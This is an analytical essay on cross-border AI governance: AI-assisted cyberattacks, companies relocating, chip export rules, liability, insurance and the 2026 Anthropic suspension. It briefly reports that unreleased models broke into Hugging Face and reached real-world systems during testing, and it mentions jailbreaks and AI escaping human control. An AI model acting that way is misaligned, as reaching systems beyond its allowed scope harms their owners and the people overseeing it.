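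In a cyberattack that uses an AI model, the model's developer, the attacker and the victim can each be in a different country. The developer's government is in the best position to stop the model's release, but its country may suffer none of the damage.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used programs that let AI agents search a network for weaknesses, try them out and learn from each failure. Security teams originally used such programs to test their own defences. The NCSC said the attacks had become cheaper largely because people can combine these programs with cheap, capable open models or buy access to other models from illegal resellers.

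The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the program that has attracted the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the Commission's payroll, leave, medical reimbursement and translation services were disrupted for more than ten days, according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). The EU had never before reported a cyberattack with an AI tool. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) reports that the official who confirmed the attack would not say who was responsible, so it may or may not have come from abroad.

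We can't estimate s from these incidents because the attackers' locations and the makers of their models are not public. But the incidents show that cheap open models are now useful to attackers. Chinese companies are among the leading suppliers of them. If a criminal uses a Chinese model against a British company, Beijing loses nothing. The same is true of Washington when a reseller illegally sells access to an American model and the buyer attacks someone in Europe.

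Some of the harm falls on the developer's own country, since criminals can use an open Chinese model against Chinese companies too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's top intelligence official has voiced concerns about AI and cybersecurity similar to those of Western agencies. Beijing could act on such concerns through its registration process for open models. But it has little reason to consider harm to a hospital in Chicago when it decides how strict that process should be.

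### Resilience as the answer to misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that they never expected slow adoption or local harm to prevent misuse. They argue that developers can't reliably prevent it either, because the same request may be innocent or criminal. For example, a user who asks a model for a persuasive email may be running an advertising campaign or stealing passwords, and the information available to the model doesn't show which. They would put the main defences in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. They also expect AI to help defenders, who can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an attack.

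Kapoor and Narayanan develop this answer in a 2026 follow-up responding to the journalist Derek Thompson. They concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They want AI-assisted security tests for hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies, and rewards for experts who find and report flaws.

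Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation, which Hendrycks and colleagues favour, would be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They say AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are well known and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They are more sympathetic to testing models before release, which could give defenders a few months to prepare.

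Intelligence agencies have reached a similar conclusion about cybersecurity. In June 2026 the agencies of the Five Eyes alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, called on organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the agencies believe that nobody can now keep AI's offensive abilities from malicious actors.

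The NCSC's account of the autumn attacks also supports the case for resilience. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen, as Martin reports. The attacking programs are noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later versions may be stealthier.

Rivalry does little to discourage this kind of protection. Suppose that foreign models cause an expected harm of 20 in a country, and that security measures costing 5 would prevent 80% of it. By spending 5, the government prevents 16 in harm whatever its rival does, and its own country gets the whole benefit. A law that makes hospitals repair their software doesn't slow any AI developer, so the country gives up none of its lead. These numbers are again illustrative, but the incentive is real. It is Kapoor and Narayanan's best answer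 to the argument from rivalry.

The argument is weaker where it relies on AI favouring defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that AI would help attackers more for now, because automated defences are not yet mature enough for organizations to rely on. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand in a month. But he also said that weaknesses organizations had tolerated for far too long were now open to attack on a much larger scale (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*, 2026), and repairs protect only the organizations that install them.

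Resilience therefore needs a competent government, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States may not have one. Congress would have to pass laws and fund them, agencies would have to work together, and someone would have to get warnings to thousands of hospitals and schools. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the lack of progress on decades of accumulated procedures and veto points. This problem has little to do with China, and an international treaty would not solve it.

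### Where each side is right

The argument that ordinary governance suffices is mostly right about accidents in everyday use, such as a misdiagnosis or a car crash. The victims are close to the people who chose the system, and the local regulator has authority over the hospital or the road even if the software is foreign. A faulty product also does little to help a country win a technological race. Governments may still neglect harms that are hard to trace, as they did with social media, but rivalry is not the main cause of that neglect.

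Accidents during development fit the argument less well. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still unreleased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer. Rules on how hospitals or banks use AI would come too late to prevent such accidents. The developer's own government can require monitoring and stronger security during training, but these precautions slow research, so a government that hopes for large gains from AI has a reason not to require them.

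The two sides are more evenly matched on cyberattacks. A developer's government has too little reason to prevent harm abroad, as people who worry about rivalry argue, but the optimists are right that the victims' government can prevent much of the damage without help from the developer's government.

Home defences are less reliable against biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker advised by an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous substances. But an attacker could order from a supplier in a country that does no screening, and a contagious disease would spread across borders. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, biological weapons are the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI, and hostile states would have the technology even if companies kept it from criminals.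 Effective screening requires countries to cooperate, but it is a more promising subject for agreement than limits on AI research because every government has a strong interest in preventing a pandemic.

AI systems that escape human control pose a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such a catastrophe as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero, and they expect defences against misuse to help here as well. If they are wrong, the harm would not stay in the country that caused it, and a careless state could harm a careful one.

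The argument about local harm is weakest for military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out. A state builds weapons to harm others, so the intended damage gives it no reason to hold back. Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison with nuclear technology suggests that rivals will race to develop military AI.

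## Whether AI firms can leave a regulator's reach

An AI developer that wants to escape its government's rules can move five things separately: its legal seat, its staff, the computers that train its models, the computers that run them for users, and its sales. Moving one rarely frees it from rules that depend on the others.

| What moves | What the move costs | Rules it can escape | Rules that still apply |
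|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Lawyers, taxes, investors' consent | Company law, limits based on a firm's nationality | Rules on sales, and on any staff or computers left behind |
| Staff | Pay, visas, people who refuse to go | Employment law, police powers over people in the country | Rules on sales, export controls on what staff know |
| Training computers | Scarce chips, electricity, construction or rent | Rules on activities inside local data centres | Rules on the finished model |
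| Computers that serve users | Often little, if another data centre has room | Local inspection and shutdown orders | Rules on sales and use |
| Sales | All the income from that market | Market access conditions | Rules of the company's home state |

A firm can register a new parent company abroad fairly cheaply, but giving up a large market may cost it billions of dollars a year. Rules on sales are therefore the most expensive to escape.

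AI companies also open foreign offices for reasons unrelated to regulation. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI has had an office in Singapore since 2024 and committed 300 million Singapore dollars ($234 million) to the country's AI industry in May 2026. Executives told Ang that they wanted to be near Asian customers and hire good engineers. One, whose company has Chinese customers, said that those customers hire local staff in Singapore because some of their researchers cannot leave China without telling the government.

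### Market access and the Brussels effect

Foreign companies that supply general-purpose models to the European market must follow the EU AI Act and generally appoint a representative in the EU. They also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and under the Act's preamble this duty applies wherever the model was trained. A developer that moved its head office and training computers to Singapore would still have the same duties if it kept its European customers.

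California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies regardless of where a company is based. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still meet the definition, and California could generally still sue it if it did business in the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a large developer would save little by giving up its Californian customers.

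Companies sometimes follow a large market's rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to maintain than two. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them, as Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note in a summary of their article *AI regulation* (2025).

Whether a rule changes a product worldwide depends on how easily the company can make a separate version for one market. Suppose a developer earns a profit of $2 billion a year in Europe and can comply with a European rule either by changing its model for everyone, which costs $200 million a year, or by maintaining a European version for $300 million. It will change the model for everyone. If the European version cost only $50 million, users elsewhere would keep the old model. Rules on training data are more likely to have worldwide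 effects, because training a second model is expensive. A company can more easily limit the effects of a rule on chatbot answers to Europe, by adding a filter there. Disclosure rules have some effect everywhere, because anyone can read a safety plan that a developer publishes for California.

If both options cost more than $2 billion, the developer would do better to leave Europe. Few rules are that expensive for a whole company, but a company may well withhold a single new product, because it loses only the profit from that product and can still release it once the rules are clearer. Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided releasing their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty, according to Lancieri and colleagues. Withholding a dangerous model protects Europeans from accidents in everyday use, but a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack them.

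Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game with several steps. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. The government can pursue the evaders or tolerate them, and companies may finally leave the market. Evasion is more likely to succeed if officials lack the technical skill or political will to close loopholes. Companies can also play governments off against one another to get weaker rules before they are set, which Lancieri and colleagues believe the French developer Mistral partly achieved in the EU. A company can therefore benefit from threatening to leave even if it doesn't intend to.

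### Warnings that companies would leave California

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor later vetoed. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could "lead world-class Californian engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the State", according to ANSA's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill* (2024). The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called this a "tired argument" and pointed out that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving away.

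Because of the veto, nobody found out whether Kwon was right. SB 53 was a partial test, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco after it took effect. OpenAI has since asked California for more regulation.

OpenAI's restructuring led to a similar warning. A nonprofit controlled the company's commercial arm, which OpenAI wanted to turn into a more conventional corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to block the change. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the opposition became too strong, although the company denied planning to leave. In October the attorneys general allowed the restructuring with conditions, and Rob Bonta of California said OpenAI had promised to stay in the state. Leaving might not have helped OpenAI, because Bonta's authority came from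 the charitable assets it had already built up in California.

California dropped the bill that OpenAI had warned about and reached a settlement on the restructuring. The companies may have stayed partly because they got much of what they wanted, so neither episode shows that companies would stay under strict rules.

### Evidence from manufacturing

In the 1970s the United States began applying stricter pollution rules to factories in counties with dirty air than to factories elsewhere. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) found that over 15 years the dirty-air counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties. Some of those jobs may have moved to cleaner counties instead of disappearing.

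*US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that the same law also led regulated American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. But *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a research review, concluded that such effects are small compared with other influences on where companies locate, such as transport costs, nearby customers and skilled workers.

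AI developers probably have less to gain from moving than these manufacturers did. A steel company could move its mill to escape a rule on smoke and still sell to the same customers, because the rule applied only to the factory. The EU AI Act applies to the product, so a developer that moves must still comply if it wants European customers. Rules on data centres are closer to the smoke rule because they apply to a facility.

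### Data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the restrictions mainly covered physical shipments, so a Chinese developer could rent better chips in a foreign data centre over the internet. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American prosecutors are investigating whether it illegally diverted Nvidia chips to China.

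In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same rule covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

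The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading chips among several buildings. The rule also applies when an owner abroad starts using its chips for Chinese customers. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Separately, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

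A Chinese developer therefore gains nothing by renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. But it might fall outside the rule's definition if it moved its parent company and headquarters there, so some Chinese companies have a new reason to move entirely.

It is too early to judge the results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed", but the rule had taken effect only the day before. Its success will depend on whether data centres identify their customers correctly. Even if they do, the rule only limits how much computing power Chinese developers can use and doesn't require them to make their models safer.

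### Running a model in another country

Training a frontier model usually requires thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model is easier to spread out, because a company can serve different users from different data centres. Cloud providers already send some requests from one region to another.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that AI law takes too little account of how models are run after training. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and a US reporting rule, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶. Neither threshold counts the computing power used to run the model, so a developer could stay below it by training a smaller model that computes more for each answer. A company could also divide a single request among computers in several countries, leaving no single regulator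 in control of the whole process.

Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor or control AI models as they run, such as recording which region handled a request or restricting a model to certain countries. Large providers already sell the technology behind 15 of them. But Ansari rated 17 of the 20 inadequate against an operator with the resources of a state, and none adequate. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement, although a second person checked seven of them and agreed on five. Ansari did not measure how often companies move their computers to avoid a rule.

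Many rules also stay in force when these computers move abroad. A hospital in Chicago must follow Illinois law wherever its model runs, and the company that sells the service still does business in the state. But Illinois loses the power to inspect the computers or have them switched off.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, the best-known AI company to have moved, left China after the US government questioned an American investment in it, not to escape safety rules. Its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own, became popular in spring 2025. The American venture capital firm Benchmark then led a $75 million investment in the company. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) reports that the US Treasury questioned the deal and Manus left for Singapore almost immediately. China Money Network's *China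 Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore, which let it avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms. Beijing reportedly approved the move.

In December 2025, Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. 荣 (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, that Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. Semafor reports that the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China.

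On 27 April 2026 China's main economic planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and ordered the companies to undo it. The announcement was one line long (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The agency used a foreign investment review system that dates from 2021. Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported case of China using the system to block a foreign takeover in AI.

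Meta and Manus complied with China's order to reverse their $2bn deal. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced on 11 August that it was becoming independent again and warned that some users might lose data. Its original founders are back in charge, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

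Beijing could enforce its order against Manus, a Singaporean company, because it still had power over the people and businesses involved. Manus had kept some presence in China, and two of its founders were there. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from advertising in China, which it would not want to risk.

Observers disagree about whether the order ended "Singapore-washing", in which a company founded in China takes on a Singaporean identity. Mohan Belani, an entrepreneur in Singapore, told Semafor that companies had expected moving there to free them from Chinese requirements, and that the Manus case showed it would not. Three Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot AI, were reportedly considering closing their overseas holding structures. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer whom Ang quotes, expects any AI startup founded in China to face intense scrutiny if it tries to sell itself to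 an American buyer.

Others blame how Manus handled the move. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Semafor that companies are supposed to plan such a move as part of their operations, not make it at the last minute. Kyle Chan, who testified on Beijing's AI plans, said anyone in the field would have known the risk of selling to Meta. Beijing reportedly accepted the move and intervened only after the sale, which supports Shao and Chan. Chinese founders can probably still set up in Singapore, but they can no longer assume they will be free to sell to an American company.

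### China's draft export controls

Since the Manus order, Beijing has been writing broader rules. Regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026, and on 16 October two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. 荣, whose piece has a title beginning "can't run away", believes the Manus case did much to bring about the new controls.

The draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require a licence for the other 26. A model would need a licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten best in the world. Chan Ho-him of the Associated Press reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters. But the draft exempts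 technology that is already public, which would include published versions of these models.

For restricted technology, companies would need permission to sell ownership abroad, license it for use there, transfer control of the company to a foreign owner or install an unpublished model on foreign servers. The draft also covers AI agents that meet certain technical thresholds, such as reliably dividing a job into at least 20 steps. If Manus's agent met one of these thresholds, Beijing could have used the rules to stop the sale to Meta before it happened.

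Chinese companies that run their own data centres overseas would get simpler licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporters have had to register some transfers since 16 October, though the ministries have not yet adopted a final list. The commerce ministry says the export controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI systems that write malicious software on their own. 荣 also sees them as a way to strengthen China's position in international AI negotiations.

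Governments that mainly feared losing AI companies might try to attract them with weaker rules, and Lancieri and colleagues thought the Trump administration's deregulation could draw companies in. But they also predicted that states would insist on their own rules for strategic resources such as computing power and training data, even if this divided the world market. China's draft and the American chip rule fit that prediction. Beijing would make it harder for companies to take their technology abroad, and Washington is trying to limit what Chinese companies can do with American chips in other countries.

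A government that can keep its developers at home has less reason to fear that safety rules will drive them away. It may still reject such rules if it thinks they would help a foreign rival catch up.

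## What liability, licensing and market discipline can do about foreign competitors

A government can pressure a foreign AI developer only through something in the government's own territory, such as the developer's bank account, its customers or the companies that host its models. It has far more power over domestic developers, who can object that a strict rule costs them money their rivals don't have to spend. Policymakers therefore need to weigh each tool's effect on the foreign competitor against its cost to domestic firms.

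### Suing a developer in another country

Suppose criminals use the Hangzhou company's model to attack the hospital in Chicago, patients die, and their families sue the company in Illinois. An American court can hear any claim against a company where it is "at home", usually the state where it is headquartered or incorporated. The Hangzhou company is not at home anywhere in the United States, so the families must show that their claim is connected to its business in Illinois.

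In 2021 the US Supreme Court let accident victims sue Ford in Montana and Minnesota because Ford advertised and sold the same car models there. In 2011 it had stopped a New Jersey worker from suing a British manufacturer in that state over a machine sold through a distributor. A Chinese developer that sells subscriptions in Chicago is in much the same position as Ford, while one that only posts its model's weights on a website looks more like the British manufacturer.

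If the court accepts the case, the families have to deliver the legal papers. China does not allow foreign litigants to do this by post, so the papers go through a government office, which can take many months. The families also need to know what the company tested before release, but under China's Data Security Law, companies need official approval to give a foreign court data stored in China.

Choice-of-law rules are more favourable to the people harmed. Courts in many countries start from the law of the place where the harm occurred. An EU regulation makes this the general rule, and Illinois courts presume that this law applies in injury cases unless another place has a closer connection. A Hangzhou company sued in Chicago could not normally defend itself by pointing to lenient Chinese rules. A country that loosens its liability law therefore helps its developers mainly against claims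 at home, which removes one motive for a race to the bottom.

Even a claim with one victim and one known developer can raise questions about which court can hear it and whose law applies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but never pursued the claim.

Collecting the money is the hardest part. If the Hangzhou company ignores the lawsuit, the Illinois court can rule against it by default, and the families can seize any property it has in the United States. If it has none, they must ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. No treaty obliges China to do so, although Chinese courts sometimes enforce American judgments on the basis of reciprocity. A Shanghai court did this in 2018 for an Illinois federal court's judgment in an ordinary commercial dispute.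 But Chinese courts can refuse if enforcement would harm the public interest, and they generally won't enforce damages that go well beyond the victim's actual loss. A judgment for billions of dollars against a leading AI company would be much harder to enforce.

### How much a lawsuit can cost

Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm.

| Developer | Assets that victims can reach | Expected cost of lawsuits |
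|---|---|---|
| Would have to pay in full | $50 billion or more | $500 million |
| Home developer | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Foreign developer | $100 million | $1 million |

Now suppose that a safety measure costing $20 million would halve the chance of disaster, preventing $250 million in expected harm. The home developer would pay for it to save $25 million in expected damages. The foreign developer would not, because it would save only $500,000. If the measure cost $40 million, neither would buy it, although it would still prevent more than six times its cost in expected harm.

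Liability is too weak even without foreign rivals. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that damages can't give a company a financial reason to avoid harms larger than it could pay for. Judges also sometimes limit damages for very large disasters because they consider unlimited liability unfair. Even the biggest developers may be unable to pay. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but that figure mostly reflects hopes of future profit, which a $50 billion disaster could destroy before any victim was paid.

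In the example, liability of this size would also do little to hold back the home developer. After buying the $20 million measure, it still expects to pay $25 million in damages, or $45 million in all, while the foreign developer expects to pay $1 million. The $44 million difference would matter to a start-up, but American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. Fear of a Chinese lead is therefore a weak reason to exempt them from this kind of liability.

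Liability also has a more serious drawback, unrelated to China. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating new risks and disclosing their findings, which plaintiffs could use against them. Because society depends on developers to discover these risks, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is partly counterproductive and that governments or neutral experts need to check developers' work beforehand.

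### American, European and Chinese liability rules

In the United States, liability for accidents comes mainly from state court decisions, a body of law known as tort law. Developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a developer that asks its model to write a computer worm during a test. The worm then escapes and damages millions of machines. OpenAI's models came close to this when they broke into Hugging Face. More than a dozen state attorneys general have since asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

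It is less clear whether a developer must pay when a criminal misuses its model. Liability may depend on whether the misuse was foreseeable, though some courts have protected gun manufacturers even when it was. Courts can impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, but they rarely add to the list. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to add AI if they consider it socially useful.

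The European Union has gone further by treating AI systems as products under strict liability in its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) explain in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. Victims must show that a product was defective and caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. If a company refuses to disclose evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative, so they don't have to sue a Chinese manufacturer in China.

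The directive protects only individuals, so an injured patient could claim compensation but the hospital could not recover the cost of its computers. It also exempts free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made carelessness easier to prove in other lawsuits, but the European Commission withdrew it in October 2025.

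China's Supreme People's Court chose the more lenient approach in opinions it issued on 7 September 2026. Fault liability applies to harm caused by AI unless an existing law sets a different standard. The court explained that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is still young, according to Zhao in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Under the opinions, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent a system is, what its developer did to prevent harm, and whether the developer could have foreseen and controlled the risk. The opinions are a policy document that guides courts in applying existing law. They create no new law but carry considerable weight in practice.

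The court's reasoning resembles the argument that strict rules would hold back a national industry. But China hasn't given its companies an unusual advantage over American developers, because most American claims also require proof of carelessness. Europe's rule is stricter, but it covers American and Chinese products alike. A foreign developer's main advantage is that people harmed by its products may never collect damages.

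Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, a jury should be able to hear the case without further evidence of carelessness. This would help particularly with foreign defendants. Plaintiffs who can't obtain documents from Hangzhou could rely on what the model did, though they would still have to find assets to seize.

### Pooled compensation for harm across borders

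An international fund could pay victims whose own courts can't reach the developer. Tran examines several similar existing schemes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, including people in countries with weak courts or no working insurance market.

Nuclear power offers the most detailed model. In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident could bankrupt them and insurers would not cover the full risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy private insurance, at first capped at about $50 million to $65 million, and added a federal guarantee above that amount. European countries later set up a similar system under the Paris Convention. It now provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state where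 the reactor is, and €300 million from the member states together.

The convention also makes the operator alone liable, without proof of fault, and concentrates claims in the courts of the country where the accident happened. Victims therefore know whom to sue and where, and nobody has to work out whether the operator, the builder or a parts supplier was at fault.

Tran sees several obstacles to copying nuclear liability rules for AI. A reactor has one operator, while an AI product may involve a developer, a company that adapted the model and another that sells it. Making the last company pay could ruin small businesses that had no way to prevent the fault. Countries with little AI industry may not want to pay for accidents caused by countries with a lot, and taxpayers may object to insuring companies that keep the profits. Rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement harder,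 since each has reasons to protect its developers and distrust the other's information. China joined neither of the main nuclear liability conventions. Tran therefore sets out principles that an institution might use, without proposing a particular one.

Such a fund could also cover only a small part of the harm. The three layers of the nuclear Paris Convention add up to €1.5 billion, less than 4% of the harm in the $50 billion example. The fund might do little to prevent accidents, too. If every developer paid the same fee, a careless one would save nothing by improving. To reward safety, fees would have to depend on how safely each developer worked, so the fund would need inspectors, and Chinese developers would have to let them in.

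Governments can do something similar without a treaty by requiring insurance from any company that sells in their market. In the earlier example, $20 billion of compulsory cover would cost about $200 million a year if the 1% risk were annual, and the $20 million safety measure would halve that premium. Even the foreign developer would then want the measure, if it valued the market enough to buy the insurance. Insurers would have to be willing to sell that much cover, and a developer with no local sales would escape the requirement.

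### Washington makes Anthropic withdraw two models

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could stop an American developer from offering a model. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary system of government testing and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use the company's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

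The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the demonstration the company reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic warned that no developer could currently prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

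The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with officials on how to release future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the licence requirement, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

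On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a general release in July. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that refuses a "voluntary" request now knows what may happen to it. The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

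The legal basis is also uncertain. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, but Fable's users receive only answers, not the model's weights or code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat providing ordinary software to foreigners in the country as a release of its source code, even though a skilled programmer could partly reconstruct that code. A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June.

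The episode lacked most of what makes a licensing system work. Developers did not know in advance which tests they had to pass, and the government acted after release, when customers already relied on the models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of a licensing regime. A statute with published tests and a right of appeal would cause less disruption and be more likely to hold up in court.

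### What the June order did for Anthropic's rivals

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. According to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, the model scored within a percentage point of Anthropic's less capable Opus 4.8 on one important test of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the timing as a deliberate response. That may be true of the announcement, but Zhipu must have started training the model before the order.

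They also argue that the order would have locked most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff were born abroad. This overstates the problem, since the export rules don't count U.S. citizens or permanent residents as foreign nationals, even if they were born abroad. A long ban could still have slowed research by excluding employees on temporary visas.

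The larger risk was to Anthropic's reputation as a supplier. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Fortune (2026) that companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States, including Chinese ones, until Washington explained its criteria. A foreign hospital that builds its software around an American model has to consider that Washington may switch the model off.

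The evidence that customers left is weaker. The payments company Ramp found that 6.1% of its customers that spend money on AI paid for platforms offering open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). The increase may have begun before June, and these platforms also offer American open models. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But most of that period came before the order, and low prices are an obvious alternative explanation.

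A predictable licence would probably drive away fewer customers than a sudden ban. More than 700 large models had completed China's filing process by the end of 2025, so domestic licensing can evidently coexist with rapid development. A strict test of dangerous abilities might slow development more, however, since the Chinese review is partly about political content.

### Licensing a model that anyone can download

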